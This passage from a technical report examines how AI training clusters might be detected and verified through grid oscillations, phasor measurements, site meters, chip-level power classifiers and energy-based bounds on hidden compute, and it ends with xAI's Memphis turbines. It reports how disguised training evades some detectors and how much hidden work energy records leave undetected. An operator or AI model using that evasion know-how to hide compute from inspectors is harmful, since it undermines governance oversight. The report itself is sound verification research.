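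There appears to be no public count of how many clusters used smoothing in late 2026. The equipment is common. The roughly 220,000 GB200s and GB300s in SpaceX's filing on Colossus 2 all have smoothing features, and Oracle says it has adopted several smoothing methods in its data centres. But the chip controls are optional and waste energy, so operators that have them may not have turned them on. Santiago Grijalva, an electrical engineer at Georgia Tech, told Utility Dive that NVIDIA's new power supplies were "a moderate big deal" but limited to its high-end systems. Older H100 clusters don't have the built-in features, and neither NVIDIA's figures nor Oracle's cover sites that use Google's or Amazon's chips.

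A strong, regular pulse is good evidence of synchronised computing. A steady waveform is much weaker evidence against it, because inference, a job with good smoothing, or a site doing no AI work could each produce one.

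## Detecting training swings from elsewhere on the grid

Any part of a training swing that the site's equipment doesn't smooth out enters the transmission network, where it slightly changes voltages, line flows and the grid's frequency. The swing usually spreads over so many lines that it becomes negligible within a few substations. But when the load swings at certain frequencies, large generators respond to it, and instruments hundreds of kilometres away may detect the swing.

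### Natural modes and resonance

The generators on a grid turn in step, and the lines between them act rather like springs. If a long line joins a northern and a southern group of generators and a fault pushes the northern group slightly ahead, extra power flows south and pulls that group back. It overshoots, and the two groups swing against each other until losses and the generators' controls absorb the energy. This swing is a natural mode of the grid, usually slower than 1 Hz when the groups are far apart.

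The damping ratio, ζ, measures how quickly the swinging dies away. At 5% damping, each swing is about 27% smaller than the one before.

A pulsing load never lets the swinging die away. It produces a forced oscillation, which has the same frequency as the load and lasts as long as the load keeps pulsing. For a load that pulses at frequency *f* and a mode at frequency *f*₀, the response compared with that to a very slow push of the same size is:

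amplification = 1 ÷ √[(1 − *r*²)² + (2ζ*r*)²], where *r* = *f* ÷ *f*₀

When the two frequencies match, the mode resonates and the amplification is 1 ÷ 2ζ, or 10 at 5% damping. For a mode at 0.25 Hz, a job with a four-second cycle is amplified tenfold, while a job with a one-second cycle has an amplification factor of only 1/15, so the same swing in megawatts has 1/150 of the effect on that mode. The length of a job's cycle can therefore matter more than the size of the cluster when detecting swings from far away.

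Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, applied this kind of calculation to 100,000 H100s on a standard model of the New England grid, which has a mode at 0.6 Hz. They assumed that every chip drops from full power to idle in each cycle, a swing of 66.7 MW. At 3% damping, a 1.67-second cycle, which matches the mode, would make power on the link to New York vary by 266 MW either side of its average, compared with 29 MW for a 2.5-second cycle.

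The assumed swing is an upper limit. The 130 MW cluster in the last section had a 39 MW swing, with an amplitude of 14.6 MW at its fundamental frequency. In the same model, that cluster would change the power flow on the link by about 156 MW at resonance but only 5 MW with a one-second cycle.

### The Florida oscillation of January 2019

The best-measured example of a regular oscillation crossing an entire grid began at a gas-fired power plant in Florida early on 11 January 2019, when a voltage-measuring connection failed. Zhu (2022) explains in slides for the Electric Power Research Institute that the false reading made a steam turbine's controls close and open its valves about every four seconds. That rhythm matched one of the grid's natural modes of oscillation, at 0.25 Hz, which involves Florida, the Midwest and New England.

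*EI Oscillation Event* (Fritch, 2019) reports power swings of 200 MW around Florida and 50 MW around New England, more than 1,500 km away. Instruments recorded the oscillation throughout the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of eastern North America. According to NERC, it lasted about 18 minutes, until a power plant's operator took a generating unit out of service.

For a rough comparison, suppose the example cluster had a four-second cycle and were at the turbine's location. The part of its power swing that repeats every four seconds would be about 29 MW from peak to trough. If the effect scales in proportion and the published figures are also peak to trough, the swing in New England would be about 7 MW. That is much smaller than ordinary flows, but its regularity could still make it detectable.

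An oscillation close to one of the grid's natural frequencies doesn't always produce strong resonance. On 27 November 2016, a source in Georgia oscillated at 0.7 Hz, close to a natural mode at 0.67 Hz. An analysis by NASPI (2018), an industry group that works on PMUs, found only a mild effect, because the mode was well damped and not sensitive to oscillations at the source's location. Many generators in the Tennessee Valley Authority's area still showed the oscillation.

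Detecting an oscillation also doesn't reveal its source. NERC (2019) recommended that the industry identify the source of a separate 0.78 Hz forced oscillation it had found in the Eastern Interconnection.

### Simulated data centres

In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) simulated many large clusters pulsing at once on two simplified grid models: the WECC 179-bus model of western North America, with 60.8 GW of load, and the NPCC 140-bus model of the Northeast, with 27.7 GW. A bus is a point where lines, generators or loads connect.

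Each data centre had a capacity of 1 GW, but only a fifth of that was fluctuating AI work. The main training job made up 90% of that work and drew 30% less power on average during its pauses, so its power swung by only about 54 MW at each site. This cycle repeated 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The table gives the largest resulting peak-to-trough changes in the grid's 60 Hz frequency.

| Simulated case | Largest frequency change |
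|---|---|
| WECC, seven 1 GW sites | About 0.2 Hz |
| WECC, same sites, generators with half the inertia | More than 0.4 Hz |
| WECC, reduced inertia, sites three times as large | About 0.5 Hz |
| NPCC, three 1 GW sites | About 0.1 Hz |

Inertia is the spinning generators' resistance to changes in speed. Halving it made the oscillation larger, but resonance mattered more. When Ko and Zhu replaced seven generators with renewable sources, inertia fell further, yet the oscillation was smaller than in the first case because the replacement had removed a mode at 1.06 Hz, close to the frequency of the training jobs' power swings. The NPCC model responded less strongly because its troublesome modes were below 0.25 Hz.

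These results are a poor guide to how far away a real cluster would be detectable. The WECC model has unstable modes at 0.852, 1.06 and 1.44 Hz, and the NPCC model has some at lower frequencies. An unstable mode has negative damping, so any small disturbance can start an oscillation that grows even without a data centre driving it. Operators try hard to avoid running a real grid in that condition. The simulations are better evidence of what makes oscillations larger. In the WECC model, for example, spreading the same total load across the grid strengthened the oscillations, because the sites could then excite modes in several places.

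The September 2026 study *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* used models whose oscillation modes were stable before the data centres began to pulse. It calculates the response at any point on the grid by multiplying the amplitude of the load's pulse by a gain that depends on the frequency and on the locations of the data centre and the observer.

One of its models has 14 generators in five areas. If a data centre at the most sensitive location pulsed with an amplitude of 10 MW at the frequency of the most critical mode, the voltage would change by 0.39% at the worst-affected point and by 0.23% at a point in a different area. This is only a calculation, but it suggests that a well-placed sensor in another area could detect a moderate swing at an unfavourable frequency.

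Such a sensor could still indicate the wrong pulse rate. In another of the study's models, loads pulsing at about 0.20 Hz and 0.12 Hz excited a mode near 0.60 Hz, because sharp-edged pulses contain energy at three and five times their basic rate. An observer who saw only the 0.60 Hz oscillation might infer a cycle of 1.7 seconds when the true cycle was 5 or 8.3 seconds.

The number of clusters is also hard to infer. In a simulation of two sites in the same area, the oscillation was about twice as large as from one site alone when they pulsed in step, but only about 3% as large when they pulsed half a cycle apart. Two independent jobs are unlikely to keep the same cadence and offset for long, so their combined oscillation would probably grow and fade. Measuring at several points helps because swings that cancel at one point may reinforce each other at another.

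### What PMUs record

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) samples the voltage and current waveforms thousands of times a second, then estimates the size, phase angle and frequency of the underlying 60 Hz wave. It reports those estimates 30, 60 or 120 times a second. Ordinary control-room readings are too slow to follow a 1 Hz swing.

An instrument needs more than two reports per cycle to identify an oscillation's frequency. A 1 Hz swing therefore requires more than 2 reports a second, and a 10 Hz swing more than 20. By that rule, even a PMU that reports 30 times a second could identify oscillations below 15 Hz.

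A sufficient reporting rate doesn't guarantee an accurate measurement, because a PMU filters out much of any signal far from 60 Hz. Sentient Energy, which sells grid sensors, says that the industry standard validates one class of PMU only up to about 2 Hz and the other up to about 5 Hz. A 10 Hz swing is beyond both limits. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study published by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in April 2026, concludes that PMUs work very well from 0.1 to 2 Hz but can underestimate faster oscillations even at higher reporting rates.

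In October 2024, ERCOT recorded an oscillation at a large cryptocurrency mine in Texas. A PMU with 30 reports a second measured it as 25 MW at about 7.5 Hz. A fault recorder at the same site, taking 20 samples per 60 Hz cycle, showed that it was actually 50 MW at about 23 Hz. The PMU's filter had halved the measured size. The frequency was wrong because 30 reports a second is too slow to capture a 23 Hz oscillation, which instead appears at roughly the difference between the two rates, 30 − 23 = 7 Hz.

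Phasor measurement units (PMUs) can measure most of a training job's slow swings reliably, but the faster ripples within each cycle need waveform recordings. Fault recorders can make these recordings, but a steady training pulse might never trigger them. Few grid companies record waveforms continuously, because of the volume of data.

An analyst can find an oscillation too small to see in a plot by splitting a long PMU recording into its component frequencies. A regular pulse then appears as a narrow peak, while random changes in load spread across the whole range. If the pulse is perfectly regular, a recording four times as long halves the random background around the peak. A longer recording helps less with training, because the cycles vary in length. Ko and Zhu assume a variation of about 10% per cycle, which would put the timing off by about a third of a cycle after ten cycles.

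Grid connection rules may also make the signal smaller. Chatterjee and colleagues list limits proposed by several grid companies. American Transmission Company, which operates in the upper Midwest, would limit oscillations above 0.1 Hz to 25 MW from peak to trough. ERCOT would prohibit repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds. The example cluster's 39 MW swing would break both limits. If smoothing reduced the swing to 10 MW, a distant observer would have about a quarter of the original signal.

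### Tracing a swing to a data centre

The simplest way to locate the source of an oscillation is to compare measurements from phasor measurement units (PMUs) and find where the oscillation is strongest. This often works, but resonance can make distant generators swing more than equipment near the source.

Another method, dissipating energy flow, follows the energy of the oscillation along the lines. In a simplified form that leaves out reactive power, the calculation for each line is:

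energy flow = 2π × ∫ Δ*P* × Δ*f* d*t*

Δ*P* is the oscillating part of the power leaving one end of the line, and Δ*f* is the oscillating part of the frequency there. If the total keeps rising, oscillation energy is flowing out along that line. An analyst can trace these flows back to the source if there are PMUs along the route. Where PMUs are sparse, the analyst may only be able to narrow the source to a region.

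Engineers at Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia, used a different method to trace a slow oscillation to one data centre. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators noticed swings of 10 to 15 MW on a transmission line in July 2025, just after another line went out of service. The operators suspected that the outage had made the local grid unstable.

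The engineers split the power flow into its component frequencies and found peaks at 0.40 Hz and multiples of it. They then compared how strongly the power on each nearby line and load swung at those frequencies. One of the two supplies to a 100 MW data centre swung strongly, but so did the line feeding the area, so they couldn't tell from the size of the swing which was the source and which was only carrying it. The relationship between changes in power and voltage showed that the data centre was the source. Day-long recordings showed that it had been pulsing before the outage, which had only forced more of the swing onto one line.

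The swing didn't travel far. It split among several lines and transformers at a large substation upstream, and the nearest power station, with a capacity of 700 MW, showed no relevant response. This is better evidence than the Florida event for how a moderate pulsing load affects the grid when it doesn't excite a major oscillation mode.

Mishra and colleagues don't identify what the data centre was running. Its swings had a frequency of about 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024, most often 0.2 Hz after that, and 0.4 Hz in the period they first examined. Each pattern lasted at least several days. A series of training jobs could produce those changes, but grid measurements alone can't confirm that this was the cause.

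Mughees and colleagues describe a much faster oscillation, at 14.7 Hz, in Northern Virginia. Investigators traced it to one of several campuses served by the affected substations. It caused visible flicker and appeared on PMUs over a wide area for nearly two hours. Mughees and colleagues attribute it to the campus's power-conversion equipment interacting with a weak part of the grid, rather than to the rhythm of its computing. An oscillation from a data centre can therefore spread widely without being a sign of training.

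They warn that operators generally can't tell which of several neighbouring data centres dominates an oscillation, but they are referring to these faster oscillations, not 1 Hz swings. The same is probably true of slow swings if the sites share a connection and the only sensor is upstream of it. Dominion could find the source of its oscillation because it had measurements from the individual supplies. If two campuses are behind one sensor, a single peak at 0.4 Hz might come from either. Two different peaks would suggest two jobs, but both jobs could be at the same campus.

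None of these three field cases is known to involve AI training. There appears to be no public case of anyone first discovering a training cluster from a distant grid oscillation.

### Who could carry out a search

Grid companies hold most PMU data, and a search over a wide area needs data from many of them. After the Florida event, PJM (2021) presented recommendations that regional operators pool their PMU data to develop shared tools for detecting oscillations and locating their sources. A government could ask for the same data to search for undeclared clusters.

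An outside observer can also measure the grid's frequency from an ordinary wall socket. The University of Tennessee runs a network of recorders that plug into such sockets, and it supplied videos of the Florida oscillation. The recorders can detect an oscillation across a region without a utility's help, but they are much less useful for tracing it to a particular site because they don't measure the power on individual lines.

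### The dispute over household voltage

Wall-socket measurements have also been used to link data centres to distortion in the shape of the voltage wave. In December 2024, Bloomberg published an analysis of readings from Whisker Labs, a company that makes plug-in home sensors for detecting electrical fire hazards. It found that more than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings came from within 50 miles of significant data-centre activity. Commonwealth Edison, the utility serving Chicago, questioned the accuracy of Whisker Labs' claims and the assumptions behind them.

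Being near a data centre doesn't prove that the data centre caused a sensor's distorted readings. A circle with a radius of 50 miles covers nearly 8,000 square miles, and data centres tend to cluster around cities, where many of the sensors are likely to be. The share of distorted readings inside those circles therefore needs to be compared with the share of all sensors inside them. A home's own appliances, or a neighbour's solar panels or car charger, can also distort the voltage at its sockets. Measuring the distortion at the substation as a nearby data centre started up or shut down would be a stronger test.

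Even if data centres did cause the distortion, it would not be evidence of training. The analysis measured harmonics, which in this context are unwanted waves at multiples of the grid's own frequency, such as 180 and 300 Hz on a 60 Hz grid. The usual measure is total harmonic distortion:

distortion = √(*V*₂² + *V*₃² + *V*₄² + …) ÷ *V*₁

*V*₁ is the size of the 60 Hz voltage wave, and the others are the sizes of its harmonics, the waves at two, three, four and more times that frequency. Power supplies can create harmonics by drawing current unevenly within each 60 Hz cycle, whether the servers are training a model, answering requests or hosting websites.

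A training swing makes the 60 Hz wave slightly larger and smaller about once a second. In a frequency analysis, this appears mainly as small components at 59 and 61 Hz, which the formula for harmonic distortion leaves out. A data centre can therefore cause strong harmonics without any training swing, or a strong swing with very little harmonic distortion.

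## Telling training from other computing with a meter at the site

An inspector who is allowed to attach a meter to a known site avoids most of the difficulties of searching from the grid. The meter records the site's whole power swing without other customers' loads mixed in, and the inspector can choose how often it takes readings. The inspector still has to work out whether the computers are training a model or doing something else and, if a rule limits the amount of computing, how much they have done.

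### A detector that follows a moving pulse

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector, described in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, for a site whose operator has declared that it runs inference. The inspector owns the meter, and the operator can't tamper with it. The detector looks for the iteration cadence, the rate at which a training job alternates between computing and synchronising.

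The cadence is hard to find because it wanders. A single overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole job by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. A pulse at 1 Hz might slide to 0.8 Hz and back again, and a test for a sharp peak at one frequency would miss it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a tone as its pitch changes:

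1. Subtract the average power, then cut the record into 16-second frames, each overlapping the previous one by half. Five minutes of data gives 36 frames.
2. Calculate the spectrum of each frame, which shows how much of the variation in power occurs at each frequency. A 16-second frame separates frequencies into steps, or bins, of 1/16 Hz, and 23 bins cover the search band from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz.
3. Divide the value in each bin by the frame's median across the band, and take the natural logarithm. This contrast is 0 for a typical bin and about 2.3 for a bin ten times stronger. Dividing by the median prevents a general rise in activity from looking like a pulse.
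4. Pick one bin in each frame so that the chosen bins form the best path through the record. A path gains the contrast of every bin it passes through and pays a charge each time it changes frequency.

The detector's score, *V*, is the average value of the best path:

*V* = (1 ÷ *N*) × max [ Σ *L*ⱼ(*k*ⱼ) − *λ* Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ]

*N* is the number of frames, *k*ⱼ is the bin chosen in frame *j*, and *L*ⱼ(*k*ⱼ) is its contrast. The penalty for moving by one bin, *λ*, is 1, which is what a path gains in one frame by moving to a bin 2.7 times stronger. A real pulse stays strong from frame to frame, so a path that follows it gains more than it loses in penalties. In random noise, the strongest bin jumps around, and following it loses much of the score. There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one efficiently by working through the frames in order and keeping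 only the best route to each bin.

Even noise gets a positive score, because some path is always the best. The inspector therefore needs a threshold, which Kimpson and colleagues set from records without a large training job. In one of their examples, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. A path that never changed frequency would reach that threshold if its bins were typically about 2.5 times as strong as the median.

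### Results on simulated sites

Kimpson and colleagues had no meter recordings from a real site, so they simulated the readings. They used Ko and Zhu's model of a training load, added the slow drift in cadence, and wrote their own model of inference. At each simulated site, one large job accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. Eight small jobs shared the rest, half of them training and half fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The detector had to distinguish sites where the large job was training from sites where it was inference.

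The test used 200 five-minute records each of training and inference, with the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of the inference records. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of the training records. It caught all of them when the cadence's typical drift was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A conventional test for a peak at a fixed frequency caught 98% with a steady cadence, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with 0.4 Hz.

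A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for continuous use. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the windows into a single test. For each window they calculated *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 windows without a large training job that scored at least as high, and converted it into a weight:

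weight = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

The test multiplies the weights together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with a middling score has a weight of 0.7, so ordinary activity makes the product shrink. A window that outscores all 5,000 has a weight of about 35, and two of those at the start would trigger an alarm within ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training job, the test raised three false alarms.

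The strongest concealment method that Kimpson and colleagues tried escaped this test in about 13% of day-long runs. In a small trial, training a model to the same standard with this method took 93% more computation. That model had only 30 million parameters (internal numbers), compared with 405 billion in the largest Llama 3 model, so the extra computation needed at full scale could be quite different.

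### What the meter has to record

The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it caught only 33% of the simulated training records. Averaging each reading over a full second reduced detection to 32%, even with 20 readings a second. If a job's power draw repeats once a second, a one-second average always covers one complete cycle, so the high and low parts cancel and the readings hardly change. A half-second average keeps about 64% of the pulse's main wave.

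The minimum of two readings a second applies to the simulated meter, which did not filter out fast variation before sampling. At that rate, a pulse above 1 Hz appears at a false, lower frequency. For example, a 1.3 Hz pulse appears at 0.7 Hz, where the detector finds it. A meter with a sharp filter would remove the pulse, so it would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search band.

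Billing meters and control-room readings are too slow to tell training from other computing, but a phasor measurement unit (PMU) is fast enough. Some large sites in the Southwest Power Pool may already have one because of the pool's connection rules. An inspector would still need to control the PMU or have another way to confirm that its readings are genuine.

If a large battery near the grid connection smooths the site's load, the inspector could put a second meter between the battery and the chips. A meter on the battery itself would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the job's power swings to keep the site's load flat. If the batteries are inside the racks, the inspector would need sensors closer to the chips.

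Some ordinary training jobs may also pulse too slowly for the detector as Kimpson and colleagues tested it. In the H100 recording from Choukse and colleagues, for example, the largest dips are 22 seconds apart, which is longer than one 16-second frame, though the dips' faster components may fall within the search band. An inspector could also search for slower cycles by using longer frames and a longer record.

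### False alarms and missing field tests

An alarm means that the site's load has a persistent pulse like that of a training job. Other activity can produce one too. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads:

- a regular stream of inference requests
- a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle
- a control loop that makes a chip's power rise and fall
- a program that calculates a model's gradients but never applies them
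- a program that carries out every step of training and then discards the result.

Three classifiers used several features of the waveform as well as the detector's score. Each labelled at least 97% of the records from every one of these loads as training. Better software can't fully solve the problem, because any program that uses only power records will give the same answer for two loads whose records are identical.

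Honest operators could cause some of these false alarms, for instance by running a large batch of test questions through a finished model with many chips working in step. The hardware itself can also create a pulse. On a real NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, Kimpson and colleagues found an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management. This should matter less at a large site, because the controls on separate cards aren't synchronized and their oscillations largely cancel out. An inspector could also record a site's known pulses in advance and check each alarm against them.

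The 96% result comes entirely from simulation, which is its biggest weakness. The training model uses published measurements, but its creators couldn't test it quantitatively because recordings from whole facilities are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues didn't check their inference model against measured power. If real inference has a more regular rhythm than modeled inference, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%. They suggest setting the threshold from a site's own records of periods without training, but this requires another way of knowing that no training was happening then. They plan to test the detector with a meter outside a real group of chips but don't yet have the equipment.

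### Closer measurements on real chips

Studies of individual chips have used real measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 AI chip and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 types of non-AI activity. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on language models that weren't in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time.

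The probe doesn't respond below 34 Hz and the site meter search stops at 1.7 Hz, so they cover different parts of the signal. The most recognisable sign of training was the optimiser update, the brief step in which the chip changes the model's internal numbers. This step depends mostly on memory speed, so the chip draws less power than during the calculations around it. The extremely high sampling rate was unnecessary, since accuracy was still 95% at about 38,000 readings a second.

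*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training using the sensors built into NVIDIA chips. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine values once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with up to eight chips working together. The classifier was 98.2% accurate, but it mistook 3.1% of the time windows without training for training. If that rate held across 100,000 chips doing other work, it would wrongly flag about 3,100 of them at any moment.

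In both studies, the classifier was less accurate on kinds of disguised training that weren't in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari detected 43–87% of the hardest cases. Gargiulo and Kulp detected 48–88%, which rose to at least 98% when they added a rule aimed at the optimiser update. The operator's own software reads the built-in sensors and could report false values, so Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on tamper-resistant readings, which today's chips don't provide.

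A classifier that works well on one set of recordings can also fail on another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to new recordings from an H200. One wrongly labeled as training 2.4% of the windows of prefill, the prompt-reading stage of inference. The other, which had also learned from examples of disguised training, mislabeled all of them. An inspector couldn't have predicted these results from how either classifier was built.

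Kimpson tested a program designed to avoid that problem by learning only what the declared work looks like and flagging everything else. The program learned from recordings of inference and an idle chip, with no examples of training. It then monitored a day of recordings in which short periods of training interrupted declared inference. It detected all 188 periods that counted towards the result. A quarter of them began while an alarm was already on, and the median detection delay for the others was three seconds.

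There was only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. The data are consistent with as many as six false alarms an hour during inference. The experiment also used one chip and a very small model, so it provides little evidence about a busy site that serves many models to the public.

This approach depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time, so an inspector would notice the mistake immediately. When the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included idle time but those used to teach the program did not, the monitor missed all 188 periods of training and raised no false alarms, which made the mistake harder to notice. If the recordings include training, the monitor can also miss training without showing any sign of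 a fault. Inspectors therefore have to control what runs while they record, repeat the recordings on several days, and regularly check the monitor with work they know to be training.

| Method | Readings per second | Tested on | Main result | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | 20, though 2 can be enough | Simulated sites | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms | The load pulses like training |
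| Probe on a chip's power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 10 million | One H200 | 97% of undisguised recordings classified correctly | The activity resembles training |
| Built-in sensors (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1 | Nine chip models | 98.2% classified correctly, with 3.1% false alarms | The activity resembles training |
| Probe and recordings of declared work (Kimpson) | 200,000 | One H200 | All 188 scored periods of training detected | The activity differs from the declaration |

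The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different data and measures of success. Installation costs differ even more, because one meter can cover a whole site, while a cluster of 100,000 chips would need 100,000 of the probes used in these tests unless inspectors monitored only a sample.

### Why a joule isn't a fixed amount of computing

A limit on training is often a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations, so an inspector may want to convert a site's energy use into a count of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined how well that works when the operator may be hiding some of the computing. They start from a simple equation for a chip's power:

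power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter measures only total energy. Energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied, the distance data travels inside the chip, and the supply voltage. On an A100, the measured average ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on values that take more energy to process. One joule could therefore power between about 51 billion and 1.3 trillion operations.

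Number format contributes a factor of 13.5, which is most of this range. The values being multiplied contribute a factor of 1.9, and the location of the data only 1.04. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't control the chip's clock speed, so they estimated the factor for voltage, at about 1.5, instead of measuring it. Even if the inspector knows that the declared work used a 16-bit format, the energy per operation can still vary between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules.

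They express the remaining uncertainty as β:

β = largest amount of hidden work that the energy record can't rule out ÷ the machine's full capacity over the same period

A β of 0.2 means that the machine could have done hidden work equal to a fifth of its capacity without contradicting the record. Capacity is the number of operations the machine could do in the declared format, so β can be greater than 1 if the hidden work used a faster format. The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place, which the inspector would have to confirm separately.

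Two limits determine β. The first comes from energy. An inspector has to accept any total that the declared work could honestly have used, so uncertainty about its cost leaves some energy unexplained. The second comes from time, because hidden work has to fit into whatever capacity the declared work leaves free. If the declared work takes up a fraction *h* of the capacity, the limits are:

energy limit = *h* × (highest declared cost − lowest declared cost) ÷ hidden cost + overhead allowance

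capacity limit = (1 − *h*) × relative speed of the hidden format

For 16-bit declared work on an A100, hidden work could use as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation, and 8-bit work can run twice as fast. The chip's idle power also varied with what it had just been doing, so the energy limit includes an overhead allowance of 0.26. The worst case is at *h* = 0.42, where the energy limit (0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51 + 0.26) and the capacity limit (0.58 × 2) are both 1.16.

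This value of 1.16 is a cautious upper bound, because it combines the least favourable values for the energy use of declared work, the energy use of hidden work, and overhead. A single real workload may not reach all three at once. In a test by Kimpson and colleagues on a real A100, hidden work worth 0.41 of the machine's capacity passed the energy check. The declared work used only 0.216, so the chip carried out almost three times as many operations as declared. For an inspector who knows the total energy and has checked the declared format, the true worst case on an A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

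More information can reduce the upper bound considerably. Each row of this table keeps the conditions above it:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it on the inspector's own chips under matching conditions | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
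| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The value of 0.059 is a best case that inspectors can't reach today. Repeating the declared work is useful only if the inspector knows the original chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say there is no trustworthy way yet to observe it. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1. They also assumed that the inspector's chips and the operator's differ little in efficiency, which they had checked only on A100s of the same model.

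Another way to reduce β is to assume that the hidden work uses a 16-bit format, as training on an A100 probably would. That lowers the first figure in the table from 1.16 to 0.66. The assumption is riskier for newer chips, because most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI.

These figures come from single A100s and the energy counter inside the chip. A site meter would also include cooling and conversion losses, which vary for reasons unrelated to the number of operations and would make β larger. Kimpson and colleagues don't offer a version for a whole facility. If 0.059 held for a site with 100,000 identical chips, hidden work equal to the full output of 5,900 of them could still go undetected.

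### Recognising work and counting it

These results are compatible with the pulse detector's success because the two methods use different information. The detector subtracts the average power and compares each frame only with itself, which removes nearly all information about the amount of computing. The energy calculation uses the total and ignores the timing. A job that pulses once a second does so whether each operation uses one picojoule or two, but at two picojoules the same amount of energy accounts for half as many operations.

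A site meter is therefore better suited to checking a ban on training than a limit on its size. If a site may run only inference, a persistent training-like pulse gives inspectors good reason to ask what caused it. If a site may train models up to a certain number of operations, the pulse will appear whether or not the operator respects the limit, and the energy record only loosely bounds the total number of operations. Inspectors would then also need other evidence, such as trustworthy records from the chips or a chance to repeat some of the declared work.

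## Following the turbines at xAI's Memphis and Southaven sites

The best-documented case of AI clusters running on behind-the-meter generation is in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI (now SpaceXAI) has relied heavily on gas turbines to power two data centres since 2024. Residents, lawyers, journalists and regulators have argued about the turbines ever since, mostly over air pollution, and in doing so have left an unusually full record of how much power the turbines could supply.

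### Colossus 1 starts before its grid connection

The Greater Memphis Chamber announced the first site, later called Colossus 1, on 5 June 2024. The building was a former Electrolux factory with 8 MW of grid power available. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), planned to raise that to 50 MW, and xAI pledged $24 million for a substation that would supply another 150 MW, according to Data Center Dynamics.

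MLGW buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. TVA's board had to approve a load that large, and did so in November 2024. TVA's chief executive said the company was obliged to serve the site but could set conditions, including that xAI reduce its demand at peak times (LPM, 2024).

By then the turbines had been there for months. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) represents local opponents of the project. *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, its timeline of events, dates the first turbines to shortly after the June announcement. Residents noticed them, and on 1 August SELC asked the county health department for any permits. The department had none, so a search of the permit files that month would have missed turbines that neighbours could already see.

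In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI was running temporary generators while MLGW worked on the first 150 MW, and that a request for another 150 MW was under review. The same month, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

The clearest utility record is MLGW's public update of 5 May (MLGW 2025). Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW from the grid, 142 MW through the new substation and 8 MW through the old one. MLGW expected to supply 300 MW by December if TVA approved the second request. It said it had no role in the turbines, which were behind the meter. But MLGW also sells gas, so its gas records contained evidence of generation that its electricity meter couldn't measure. MLGW mentioned in the same update that xAI had paid for an eight-inch connection to increase the site's gas supply.

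The site's Tesla Megapack batteries have a combined output of 150 MW. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* describes them as a backup for outages and periods of high demand. The batteries have to recharge, so they don't add to the energy supply, but they can change when the site draws power from the grid. xAI has agreed with TVA and MLGW to cut its grid use when demand is high. If it used the batteries to do this on a hot afternoon, metered demand could fall by up to 150 MW while the chips kept working. An observer might then mistake the site for a cryptocurrency mine, which often shuts down at such times.

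### Counting turbines from the air

On 9 April 2025 SELC released aerial photographs showing 35 turbines at Colossus 1, 20 more than xAI had applied for. SELC's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* gives their combined capacity as 422 MW, an average of 12 MW each.

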